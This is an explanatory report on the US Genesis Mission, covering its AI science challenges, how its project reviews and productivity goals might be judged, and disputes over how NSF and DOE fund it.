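The drug discovery challenge goes further and promises to double the number of new treatments by halving development time. Faster development alone would not do this. Suppose 50 drugs that will eventually succeed enter development each year, and each takes ten years. Cutting that to five years would get each drug to patients sooner, but after a temporary surge, only 50 would still arrive each year. To double that number, researchers would have to find more good candidates or prevent more of them from failing.

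HHS calls chronic disease its flagship challenge. Researchers would link health records and genetic data with the Environmental Protection Agency's measurements of chemicals, then try to separate causes from coincidences. For example, children who live near a busy road may have more asthma because of exhaust fumes, or because their homes are damper. Following the same children for years can show whether the exposure came before the illness. Robots would also test the biological effects of common chemicals. Since 10,000 chemicals make about 50 million pairs, too many to test, researchers would use simulations to estimate the effects of untested mixtures.

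The main obstacle in childhood cancer is the small number of patients. About 15,000 American children receive a diagnosis each year, but they have hundreds of distinct diseases. If there were 300 diseases, each would average 50 new patients a year, scattered across the country. Training a model on data from all of them might reveal patterns in one cancer that help with another.

### Veterans' health records and DNA

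The VA's contribution is probably the least new. It has worked with DOE since 2016, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory already holds copies of VA health records and DNA data from the Million Veteran Program, to which more than a million veterans have donated DNA. Researchers analyse the data in a secure system with access to the Frontier supercomputer. They have published more than 50 papers, on subjects such as suicide prevention and prostate cancer, and trained AI models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text.

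In 2025, VA Secretary Doug Collins disclosed that agreements to use DOE's supercomputers were still unsigned and that some would expire that September, according to KFF Health News' *A Million Veterans Gave DNA To Aid Health Research*. The July 2026 list describes the data as still at Oak Ridge, which suggests that the partnership continued.

The VA now wants to add data from other agencies, such as Medicare records, and improve its predictions of problems including suicide, homelessness and frailty. Predictions of rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose 200 of 100,000 veterans will have a crisis in the next month. A model that flags 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 160 veterans who need help and 4,990 who do not. Only about 3 percent of its warnings would be correct. That could be good enough for deciding whom to phone, but not for decisions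 that could harm people flagged by mistake.

### Safeguards for patient data

The agencies have promised to protect patients' data but have published few detailed rules. The most specific plan, for childhood cancer, is to use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central computer, which combines them. The records never leave the hospital, but an attacker can still sometimes work out details about patients from the weights, especially when a disease is rare. Hospitals can reduce this risk by adding random noise or limiting who sees the changes.

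Veterans' records leave the VA, so their safety depends on the secure system at Oak Ridge. Early in the partnership, the VA said it had put "all reasonable safeguards" in place there.

In a letter 12 days before the announcement, Representative Josh Harder supported NIH's entry into the mission but called for strong cybersecurity and privacy safeguards (Rep. Harder's office, 2026). He also warned that NIH might need extra money to avoid taking funds from other research. As an example of the benefits of sharing data, he cited the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures supported by NIH and DOE. It provided the training data for AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning AI system that predicts such structures.

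Bhattacharya called scepticism about AI and patient data "healthy" and promised responsible governance and data security "from the outset". He did not explain who would approve requests for data or what companies could do with it, although DOE plans to open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies", according to the mission's official website. Removing names would not fully protect patients, since DNA can identify a person and their relatives. Veterans agreed to share their records for research, and the agencies still need to settle whether their consent covers training a commercial product.

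### NSF's remote laboratories and computing resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding 20 automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely. A chemist could program an experiment, have robots in another state run it, and then download the results. The laboratories cover fields including biology, chemistry, metals and electronics. Some already exist, such as Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry, which will receive up to $20 million over four years, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*.

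NSF planned the network before the Genesis Mission existed, with a budget of up to $100 million. The awards came to $380 million, so the mission may have helped the network grow. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding up to $20 million and will help the laboratories publish their data quickly and in standard formats. This should make the results much easier for outsiders to use than health or weapons data. In its announcement, NSF did not explain how it would divide time among users or screen requests for dangerous biological experiments.

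NSF also supports a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data, software and training. In July, NSF encouraged scientists to apply to its existing programmes with proposals that fit the Genesis Mission. Grant winners may be able to use both NAIRR and the mission's own resources. Another new project will connect NAIRR to scientific data collections, according to the University of Wisconsin's CHTC (2026).

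UIDP wrote that NAIRR increasingly appears to serve only the Genesis Mission. If so, scientists whose work does not fit the challenges could lose a source of computing time. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* describes the mission as building on NAIRR and promises to expand opportunities for researchers across the country, but it does not promise to reserve computing time for other work.

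### Defence data and biological threats

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, plans to contribute decades of data on aeronautics, water flow and sound, along with sensor readings, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. Engineers could use the data to train fast models of how air flows around an aircraft. The department is also developing DB-FORGE, its biosecurity computing system, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

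The biological threats challenge involves several agencies. One aim is to find unfamiliar pathogens by reading all the genetic material in an environmental sample, such as wastewater, and using AI to flag anything unusual. Another is to improve the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens, but someone could use AI to design a dangerous sequence that looks different. To catch it, screening would have to predict what the DNA does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is to set the methods for testing the screening.

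These plans partly address an objection from Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Lawrence Livermore. In Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026), he warned that faster science could also produce dangerous results, such as a guide to making biological weapons. He suggested using some of the mission's resources for countermeasures and cybersecurity. The July list includes work on both, but no information on who would review biological models before release.

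### Weapon parts and nuclear forensics

The Defense Department and NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons arm, want AI to help design parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. Engineers already use simulations to do this, but the simulations take a lot of work to prepare. An AI agent would turn a part's requirements into a simulation, divide the part's shape into small cells for the calculation, and pick out the results that need an expert's attention. It would also suggest which physical tests would be most useful.

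The agencies hope to cut development from years to months. They identify large metal castings and forgings as a particular bottleneck. AI could speed up the design of these parts, but a foundry would still have to make and inspect them.

Nuclear forensics, which was already on the February list, traces radioactive material to its source. The shapes of tiny particles can reveal how someone processed the material, so AI could compare microscope images with those of known samples. After a nuclear explosion, AI would help analyse the debris and reconstruct the bomb's design. NNSA wants faster answers to make the threat of American retaliation more credible. The models will probably depend heavily on simulations and old test data because there are few real explosions to learn from, and a confident mistake could lead to retaliation against the wrong country.

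Herbert Lin of Stanford told Scientific American that nobody is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons. He worried more that people would treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", especially when assessing a possible attack. DOE headquarters, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

The July list partly addresses Lin's concern. Weapon designers would supervise the AI and be able to trace the reasons for its choices. Experts would remain responsible for important technical judgments about the nuclear stockpile, and systems that look for secret weapons programmes would attach a confidence score to their findings. The entry on nuclear forensics has no comparable requirement for human review or confidence scores, although a mistake there could do the most harm.

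## How to tell whether a project worked

The Department of Energy (DOE) gives each small Genesis Mission team six months to show, in numbers, that AI improves its research. DOE then holds a "go/no-go" review. A small fraction of the teams will go on to a three-year project, and the other projects will end after nine months. Each team proposed its own measures of success, so the reliability of its result depends heavily on how fair its comparison is. The mission's national goal, to double scientific productivity within a decade, is harder to check because officials have not decided what they want to double.

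### The six-month review

The Department of Energy devotes one sentence of its call for applications to performance goals. It expects each Phase I team to show "progress towards demonstrating AI advantage" in its focus area. Earlier in the call, it sets a higher standard by asking teams to work out whether their approach is on course for a "transformative scientific capability" that would justify more money. A modest gain on a small test would probably meet the first standard but not the second, and the call gives no pass mark for either.

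Some topics do have numerical aims. In the fluid-flow topic, officials hope AI will make the design of energy technologies five to ten times faster and cut operational inefficiencies by 15 to 25 percent. A single nine-month project is unlikely to achieve this, so the figures are better treated as general aims than as a threshold each project must meet. Requirements on method are stricter in one cybersecurity focus area, where teams that protect scientific AI models against attack must use benchmarks (standard tests) and measure how much the protection reduces accuracy.

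Because teams choose their own measures, they can pick tests they expect to pass. Expert reviewers saw the proposed measures before DOE selected the projects and could object to easy ones.

The review decides whether a team is eligible for Phase II, but funding then depends on Congress, the Department of Energy said in April. Teams in the 12 focus areas that were closed to Phase II in 2026 will also have a review, although officials had not decided which areas to include in 2027, according to department slides from the same month.

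A project that ends after nine months may therefore have worked but lost out to stronger ones. A careful team may also find that AI does not help, which would answer the question DOE asked but leave no reason to fund the project further.

The large Phase II projects have no six-month test. Their lead institutions must report on progress every year, and in April DOE added the possibility of a midterm review.

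### Applying before the results are in

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the selections late, but it does not appear to have moved the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II. In late August, its listing on Grants.gov still gave the deadline as 17 December 2026. Its *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), a notice updated on 7 October, still linked to the April version of the call.

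The table shows how the deadline affects teams that start at different times. The October date is hypothetical and represents a team whose negotiations took longer.

| Start of work | Weeks of work by 17 December | Earliest review | Review after a three-month extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July, as DOE had hoped | 24 | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 22 July, the day of the announcement | 21 | 22 January 2027 | 22 April 2027 |
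| 1 October | 11 | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

Even on the original schedule, Phase II applications would have been due two weeks before the reviews. DOE may have intended this, because the call describes the application as part of the go/no-go process. Reviewers could then read the December application alongside the later results. But a team that started in October would have to describe a three-year project after 11 weeks of work. It could apply late, since the call remains open, but DOE may reject late applications without reading them.

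A full three-month extension moves the review to the end of the nine-month project. A team that waits for a slow experiment may have to keep its staff together without knowing whether it will get more money.

### What a tenfold speedup is worth

Suppose a materials project takes 100 days, including 30 days of simulation. If AI makes the simulation ten times faster, it takes three days instead of 30, and the project takes 73 days. The whole project is then about 1.37 times faster (100/73).

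The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

where p is the share of the time that the step used to take and s is how many times faster the step becomes. The share usually matters more than the speedup:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if the step is 10 times faster | If it is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
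| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.91 |

A team that reports a thousandfold speedup in one step, but not that step's share of the project's work, has left out the more important number. The exception is when a very fast step lets researchers do something they would never have tried before, such as simulating a million alloys instead of ten. The right measure is then whether they find a better alloy, because no earlier project of that size exists for comparison.

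### What makes a comparison fair

A fair test of AI advantage needs at least three things:

- a baseline that the team fixes before it sees the results
- results of the same quality from both methods
- a count of all the costs, including people's time

The baseline should be the best conventional method available, even if the laboratory used a different one. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers that used AI to solve the equations that describe fluids. Of the 76 papers that reported beating a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak baseline. Some compared their AI with an outdated method, and others ran the conventional program at a much higher accuracy than the AI, which made the conventional program look slow. DOE's fluid-flow teams could easily make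 the same mistakes.

When AI proposes ideas, their quality matters as much as how fast they can be tested. Suppose chemists test 20 catalysts a week and one in five works, so they find four. An AI system with a robot tests 200 a week, but only one in 100 works, so it finds two, half as many as the chemists.

Time spent checking results and preparing data can also reduce the speedup. Suppose the researchers in the 100-day project spend seven days checking the AI's simulations. The project then takes 80 days, and the speedup falls from 1.37 to 1.25. If they also spend 20 days preparing data to train the model, the first project takes 100 days and the AI saves no time. Spread over ten similar projects, that preparation adds only two days to each, and the speedup is 1.22. A nine-month project may include most of the preparation but little of the later benefit, so teams should report preparation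 time and later time savings separately.

#### Luck

Few teams will have time to repeat their tests often. In the first version of the example, AI cuts the project's time by 27 percent. Suppose that time typically varies by 30 percentage points from one run to the next, for reasons unrelated to AI. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the saving would be about 19 points, so the saving could well be luck. Reducing the standard error to ten points would take about 18 runs of each method, which is feasible when a run takes minutes but not when it needs a week of beam time.

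DOE has announced 283 Phase I projects, enough that some are likely to look successful by luck. If AI helped none of them, and each had a one in 20 chance of seeming to succeed anyway, about 14 would look promising. If one team in ten advances, those 14 could fill half of the roughly 28 places. AI will surely help some of the teams, but DOE could still ask the finalists to repeat their main result on new data before it commits millions of dollars to each.

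#### Judging a trajectory

DOE also accepts evidence that a method improves as it gets more data or computing power. Such evidence is useful for a method that does not yet outperform the alternatives but might later.

Suppose a model's error is 20 percent when it is trained on 1,000 measurements, 14 percent with 2,000 and about 10 percent with 4,000. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 30 percent. If the conventional method has an error of 3 percent, then at that rate the model would need about four more doublings to beat it, for a total of about 64,000 measurements.

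Whether that is good news depends on how long each measurement takes. An automatic instrument making one a minute could collect the remaining 60,000 in six weeks, but at one a day they would take 164 years. The trend may also flatten long before then, for instance because the instrument itself has an error of 5 percent, so an improving curve alone does not show that the project will ever reach the threshold.

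### What would it mean to double American science?

Something that doubles in ten years grows by about 7.2 percent a year, because 1.072 to the tenth power is about 2. If it starts at 100, it should reach about 107 after one year and 141 after five.

There is still no agreement on what the programme should double. Officials have variously promised to double productivity, research output and the pace of discovery, which need not rise together. If output doubled while spending and staff grew by half, productivity would rise by only a third.

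Output is hard to define as well. Papers and patents are easy to count, but a paper that opens a new field counts the same as one that nobody reads. New drugs or working reactors matter more to the public, but they can take more than ten years to develop.

Economists measure research productivity more broadly, by dividing growth by the number of researchers it takes to produce it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that American research productivity on this measure halves about every 13 years. Continuing to double the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

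The choice of measure decides how much AI would have to contribute. In the table, the growth rate for papers is an assumption.

| Measure, starting at 100 | After ten years on the existing trend | How far AI must raise it to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, if they grow 3% a year anyway | 134 | 1.5 times |
| A measure with no trend | 100 | 2 times |
| Research productivity, if it halves every 13 years | 59 | 3.4 times |

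The choice of baseline year matters too. Suppose output falls from 100 to 90 in one year because of budget cuts or a change in how officials count it. An agency that used the lower year as its baseline could announce that it had doubled output at 180 instead of 200.

The executive order requires the Energy Secretary to report to the President on the mission every year, so DOE is assessing its own programme. An outside body would be more credible. The National Science Foundation's statistics office already collects figures on research spending, researchers and publications, and it could publish a baseline now. Agreeing on one in 2035 would be much harder, because everyone would know which measure had improved most.

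Individual projects could also succeed while the national figures barely change. If every American researcher became 1.37 times as productive, as in the earlier example, the gain would equal about four and a half years of the growth the goal requires. If only one in ten did, total output would rise by 3.7 percent, about half a year of that growth. The mission therefore depends on whether other scientists adopt the teams' methods, and no six-month review can measure that adoption.

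### What studies of scientists have found

Two large studies suggest that scientists who use AI publish more. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and checked its classifications against those of experts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

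Scientists with large groups, plenty of money and good data may be both more productive and more likely to use AI, so the finding does not mean that AI tripled anyone's output. The study also covers several decades of AI methods, most of them very different from the agents that Genesis teams use.

Hao and colleagues also found that research that used AI covered a range of topics almost 5 percent narrower, and that the researchers engaged 22 percent less with one another's work. They suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have a lot of data. DOE's programme could add to this, because it favours teams with data ready to use. Paper counts could then rise while scientists explored fewer new questions.

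*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether scientists who use chatbots produce more papers. It covered about 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before journal review, from 2018 to mid-2024. The researchers used a detector of AI-written text on the abstracts to estimate when each scientist had started using a chatbot. They then compared these scientists' output with that of others whose abstracts showed no signs of AI use. Output was about a third higher among users on a server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and more than 50% higher on servers for biology and social science.

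Comparing the same people over time is a better design, but it still doesn't establish cause and effect, because a scientist with three finished projects has more reason to try a chatbot than one with none. The detector also misses people who carefully edit the chatbot's text.

The greater difficulty is that a chatbot may have helped these scientists write faster without helping them discover more. Among papers that people had probably written themselves, those in more complex language were more likely to be accepted for publication. Among papers with signs of AI writing, those in more complex language were less likely to be accepted, which suggests that polished text was hiding weaker work. An agency that measured productivity by the number of papers would count the weaker ones too.

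AI has improved greatly since mid-2024, so neither study is strong evidence of what current systems can do. Both are more useful as warnings about measurement. DOE could do better because it holds reviewers' assessments of thousands of applications. It could compare what the teams that narrowly won funding and those that narrowly missed it achieve over the next few years. The two groups should be similar at the start. The comparison would measure the effect of the whole award, including the money, so DOE would still need the teams' own tests to isolate the effect of AI.

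### What DOE has to report after one year

"We're going to show quite a lot of results this year," Gil told FedScoop as the Department of Energy (DOE) prepared to unveil a "minimum viable product", an early version with only the essential features. In March 2026, DOE's list of what the mission already had was mainly organizational: an executive order, a consortium, coordination among the 17 laboratories and "building momentum" with partners.

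By late November there was more to report, though much of it was of the same kind:

| Reported progress | Kind of evidence | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| 297 projects selected | Activity | Whether the projects work |
| About 70 organisations in the consortium | Participation | What they have contributed |
| $2.5 billion in industry pledges | Promised resources | How much researchers use |
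| Video of the shared platform | Demonstration | Whether it saves teams time |
| Phase II teams' earlier work | Research results, of varying quality | Whether the gains hold on full-scale problems |

The first four rows are normal for a research programme in its first year. DOE could not have held a six-month review of any of the 283 Phase I projects by November, because none had been under way for more than about four months. DOE made real progress by running a very large competition quickly, but the selections are not evidence that science has become more productive.

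Gil came closest to citing scientific results in October, when he said the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", according to the Department of Energy, but his statement included no measurements. The best published support comes from the MIT physicists, who reported both the gain in precision and the amount of computing required, including a case in which AI increased it. Much of this work began before DOE chose the teams, so it is better evidence for AI in science than for the effect of the awards.

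In an interview with Zhang for the mission's first anniversary, Gil described his vision of an "Internet of Science". That is a plan for what the mission could become, so it can't yet count as a result.

The first six-month reviews should provide much better evidence. The call requires all the research to be suitable for publication, but papers can take a year or more to appear, and scientists are less likely to write up a method that failed. DOE could avoid this bias by publishing a short table for every Phase I project with the baseline, the result, the number of runs and the costs. If it publishes only the successes of the 28 or so teams that advance, people outside the department won't know how often AI made no difference.

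## Where the money comes from

Federal agencies are paying for the Genesis Mission largely out of their ordinary research budgets, because Congress has given it little money of its own. Critics ask what other research the money would have supported. At the Department of Energy (DOE), the first two rounds of funding totalled about twice the new money available, so existing budgets probably covered the rest. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), officials held back more than $1 billion that Congress had meant for research in fiscal 2026, but there is no public proof that it went to Genesis.

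### The hearing of 22 July

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, testified before the House Science Committee on the morning of the Genesis summit. He was the only witness at the hearing on the fiscal 2027 budget request, according to the committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Kratsios said the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. If he is right on both points, Genesis will take a growing share of that funding.

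Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know whether the agencies were using money that Congress had granted for something else. She asked about nearly $1 billion that she said NSF was taking back from its directorates, the divisions that fund broad fields such as biology. She also asked about a $1.5 billion project that *Nature* had traced to Kratsios's own office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Two weeks later, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) quoted the main exchanges in a letter to him:

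| Asked by | Question | Kratsios's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Where is the nearly $1 billion, and is any of the $5 billion from NSF's appropriation? | "I'm not familiar with those details, I would refer you to NSF." |
| George Whitesides, Democrat of California | Does anyone at OSTP play a role in approving individual NSF grants? | No one does |
| Whitesides | Does OSTP help decide on groups of grants? | He did not know what a "grouping" of grant decisions was |

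Lofgren also showed a chart, which Democrats had received from a source at NSF, of how the agency prepares its funding opportunities. The chart had "Coordination with DOGE and WH" labelled as outside the normal workflow, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting group, and WH is the White House. Kratsios replied that the White House does not decide which proposals NSF funds, and that his office only makes sure agencies follow the President's priorities.

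The chart is about funding opportunities, which set out what scientists may apply for. A White House official could shape these opportunities without seeing an application, so the chart and Kratsios's denial could both be accurate.

Whitesides then cited figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research funding, showing that NSF had made 55 percent fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than in 2024 and awarded 30 percent less money. These figures imply that the average grant grew by more than half (0.70/0.45 ≈ 1.56). Whitesides said that early-career scientists and small laboratories lose out when an agency makes fewer, larger grants. Kratsios promised to look into the numbers and said he wanted them to rise, but at a "responsible" pace.

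Republicans were friendlier. The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, suggested that NSF's expert reviewers were biased because university faculty lean liberal, and Mike Haridopolos of Florida praised the administration's funding for NASA.

In a letter of 6 August, the Democrats said Kratsios had apparently misled the committee. By then *Nature* had reported that $300 million from NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate would go to an OSTP-led programme called Grand Research Challenges. The Democrats asked for a briefing by 14 August, but as the minority they could not force him to give one.

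In October, FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reported on federal records showing that DOGE had initiated grant terminations at NSF. The records also indicate that the White House had flagged awards to cut. They show that people outside NSF influenced which scientists kept their funding. They do not prove that Kratsios's answers were false, because ending an existing grant is different from approving a new one, and the White House has many offices besides OSTP.

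### What happened to NSF's money

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026 and rejected the President's proposal to cut the agency's budget by 57 percent, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026). NSF was slow to award the money. In June it temporarily stopped making grants, Grant Witness (2026) reported. It also cut many programme budgets by up to 30 percent, including $200 million from biology, according to Eos, and a memo instructed staff not to tell grant recipients about the changes.

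By mid-September NSF had made 6,200 grants and committed $6.3 billion, compared with 8,600 grants and $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). The amount committed was therefore 22 percent lower, a smaller gap than the 30 to 40 percent that the Democrats had cited for the end of June. NSF did not catch up, and on 2 October the *New York Times* reported that it had withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

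The reported destination of the money is confusing, partly because the figure of $1.5 billion has been attached to several things:

- **The OSTP-backed project.** Lofgren's question implied that nearly $1 billion of its cost would come from NSF. UIDP summarised the *Nature* report differently, as an allegation that about $1.5 billion of NSF money would go to White House initiatives such as Genesis.
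- **X-Labs.** NSF announced this programme in May to fund independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. Unnamed sources told *Science* they suspected that the June cuts were meant to pay for it.
- **Twelve funding competitions.** NSF announced more than $1.5 billion for foundational research across science and engineering.

These may overlap, and it is unclear whether X-Labs and Grand Research Challenges are connected. Grand Research Challenges is easy to confuse with the National Science and Technology Challenges, the Genesis Mission's list of problems.

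NSF's Genesis awards count towards its total, so they cannot have caused that total to fall. They could have caused part of any fall in its other grants. The remote laboratories and data projects that NSF announced in July come to about $483 million, which is less than 6 percent of its budget even if NSF charged all of it to fiscal 2026.

The money NSF had not spent by the end of September cannot have paid for Genesis awards either, but it might in future. Quinn reported that NSF did not have to return unspent funds to the Treasury this year. A delay still does harm, because a laboratory that waits a year for a grant may have to lay people off.

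The slowdown may also have simpler causes. NSF has lost roughly a third of its staff since January 2025 and has had no permanent director since that April. Kratsios attributed the delay to bringing grants into line with the administration's priorities.

### When an agency needs Congress

Whether NSF broke the law depends on how it moved the money. Congress does not usually approve each research programme separately. It funds NSF through six accounts, the largest of which pays for most research, and generally gives more detailed directions in a statement that accompanies the law. The main rules are:

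| What officials want to do | Example | Do they need Congress to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Move money within an account | Spend biology money on AI research | Usually not, but they often have to notify the appropriations committees |
| Move money between accounts | Use research money to build a telescope | Yes |
| Give money to another agency | Send NSF funds to DOE | Yes, unless NSF is paying for work that serves its own purposes |
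| Cancel the spending | Leave the money unused until it expires | Yes |

NSF can therefore put a good deal of research money into Genesis without a vote, as long as the work falls within the purpose of the account. OSTP's whole budget is only about $8 million, so it could not pay for a $1.5 billion programme and would have to persuade or direct other agencies to fund it.

The last row covers impoundment. Under a 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress and release the money if Congress does not agree within 45 days of session. Officials have more room to delay spending than to cancel it, particularly when the money remains available for another year, as NSF's does.

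Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, called the 30 percent cuts to NSF directorates "entirely illegal" under the funding law that Congress passed in January. Eos reported that NSF appeared to be defying a congressional directive about its directorates. Lofgren's case is strong if Congress put that directive in the law itself. If the directive appears only in the accompanying statement, NSF has ignored what Congress asked for but may not have broken the law. Agencies usually follow such statements anyway, because the same committees write their next budget.

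### Does Genesis displace other research at DOE?

Most of the DOE money comes from the department's regular annual appropriations or from funds that the national laboratories can spend on research they choose, according to the think tank IFP.

By a rough calculation, about half of the Genesis money must have come from DOE's existing budgets, even if all of DOE's new money went to the programme. Congress raised the budget of DOE's Office of Science by 1.9 percent for 2026, or about $157 million, to $8.4 billion, Physics Today reported. The 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million, which brought the new money to about $307 million. DOE announced $320 million in awards in December 2025 and offered $294 million in the March call, for a total of $614 million, twice the amount of new money.

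DOE did not necessarily take $307 million away from other scientists. Some of the December awards paid for work that DOE had already planned, and renaming that work took no money from other projects. The March call also drew on money from earlier years and from offices outside the Office of Science. However, the calculation does not adjust for inflation. If costs rose by 3 percent, the Office of Science needed about $247 million more to keep its existing work going, more than the whole increase.

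Congress caused part of the shift towards computing. It gave the Office of Science's advanced computing programme a 7.7 percent increase, the largest of any programme in the office. The other programmes grew by less than 1.9 percent on average.

#### Nuclear and particle physics

The most specific claims that Genesis is displacing other research concern nuclear physics. They come from *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells software for writing grant applications. The post reports that nuclear physics grants have fallen by 18 percent and that DOE is redirecting a further 10 percent to AI work under Genesis. As a result, it says, one in three researchers whose grants expire in fiscal 2026 will not get them renewed. In another post, Granted AI raises similar concerns about particle physics and argues that in a flat budget, any money for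 Genesis must come from other work.

These figures call for caution because the company has an interest in alarming grant applicants. They also do not quite add up, since an 18 percent cut followed by a 10 percent cut reduces a budget by about 26 percent. To reach one in three, the company must have made a further assumption, perhaps about how many grants expire this year.

Even if the figures are right, Genesis is not the main cause, since it would account for $8.20 of the $26.20 lost from each $100, or less than a third. The company also describes the 10 percent as a Genesis mandate, but Trump's executive order set no such percentage, so DOE would have to have set it.

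A shift of that size is plausible, however. The March call was worth about 3.5 percent of the Office of Science's annual budget. Nuclear and particle physics depend on accelerators and detectors that are expensive to run and hard to scale back, so savings tend to come from grants. If a programme spent 35 percent of its budget on grants, taking 3.5 percent of the total budget entirely from grants would cut them by 10 percent.

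Some of that money goes back to the same fields. MIT's large project on the strong force and Fermilab's on chips for particle detectors both serve nuclear or particle physics. A physicist who loses an ordinary grant could win a Genesis one, but only if AI suits the problem. That would be harder for someone who builds detectors by hand or works on a theory with little use for AI.

#### Gil's reply

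Gil rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis in an interview with Zhang published on 20 November.

The dispute is partly about what "diverting" means. Congress has usually tied money in DOE's spending laws to individual programmes such as nuclear physics, which limits how much officials can move between them. But a programme manager can follow that rule and still spend nuclear physics money on AI projects within nuclear physics. Gil could fairly say that he had diverted nothing, even if a researcher whose grant DOE did not renew had good reason to think the money went to Genesis.

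The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the critics' charge. DOE has very probably spent money on Genesis that would otherwise have gone to other research, but the public figures do not show how much. DOE could settle the question by publishing how much each programme contributed to Genesis and what share of its expiring grants each programme renewed in each of the past five years.

Genesis is also not the main reason American science has less capacity to grow. Lofgren cited a report that major research universities accepted 15 percent fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Admissions had already fallen in 2025, before Trump created the mission.

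### The budget for 2027

The White House's 2027 budget request would affect other research far more than Genesis does. It includes $1.2 billion for DOE's new AI and quantum office and would cut NSF's budget by $4.8 billion, to $4 billion. Widder reports that NSF would then fund 7 percent of grant applications, down from 19 percent.

Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at OSTP under President Biden, welcomed the money for Genesis but worried that it came alongside such a large cut. "It's not a competition," he said of research at DOE and NSF (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). NSF replied that its work complements DOE's and that the two agencies coordinate.

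Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion proposal, and House appropriators proposed a much smaller cut to NSF than the President had. Their bill would still cut NSF's budget by 20 percent, to $7 billion, and NASA's science budget by 18 percent, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Research funding could therefore fall, as Kratsios forecast, even if Congress rejects most of the President's cuts.

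Some of the proposed cuts look larger than they are. The White House proposed a 54 percent cut for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. According to APS News (2026), that cut includes hundreds of millions of dollars for one-off projects that Congress added in 2026. Without them, the cut would be similar to the 28 percent the White House proposed the year before.

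Congress funds NSF and DOE in separate bills, so cutting NSF would not automatically free money for DOE. The agencies still compete indirectly, because appropriators must fit all their bills within an overall total.

#### What the Senate draft would allow

The Senate Appropriations Committee set a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices. That is about 56 percent more than the roughly $300 million Congress had provided by July, so the mission could still grow.

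The ceiling limits how much the three offices may spend on Genesis from their budgets and provides no separate funding. If those budgets stay flat and DOE spends up to the limit, the offices' other work will have to shrink. The ceiling would stop DOE from moving more money from that work to Genesis, but only if DOE respects it. The committee put the ceiling in the statement that accompanies its bill, so it may carry less force than a limit in the law.

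The stopgap law that now funds DOE expires at midnight on 11 December. In late November Wilkinson noted that Congress would return with less than two weeks to agree on a final budget. Congress could instead pass another stopgap, which would keep existing projects going. But it could delay the second Genesis competition, planned for fiscal 2027, because such laws normally bar agencies from starting new programmes. If Congress does neither, parts of the government will shut down six days before the small teams' applications for three-year projects are due.

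#### Gil's case to Congress

Gil has been asking Congress for more support for months. In June he told Axios that the mission needed more research money and a bipartisan law establishing it permanently if it was to last (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In April he had said he was particularly concerned about a shortage of government supercomputers for AI, Liu reported. In November he had told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

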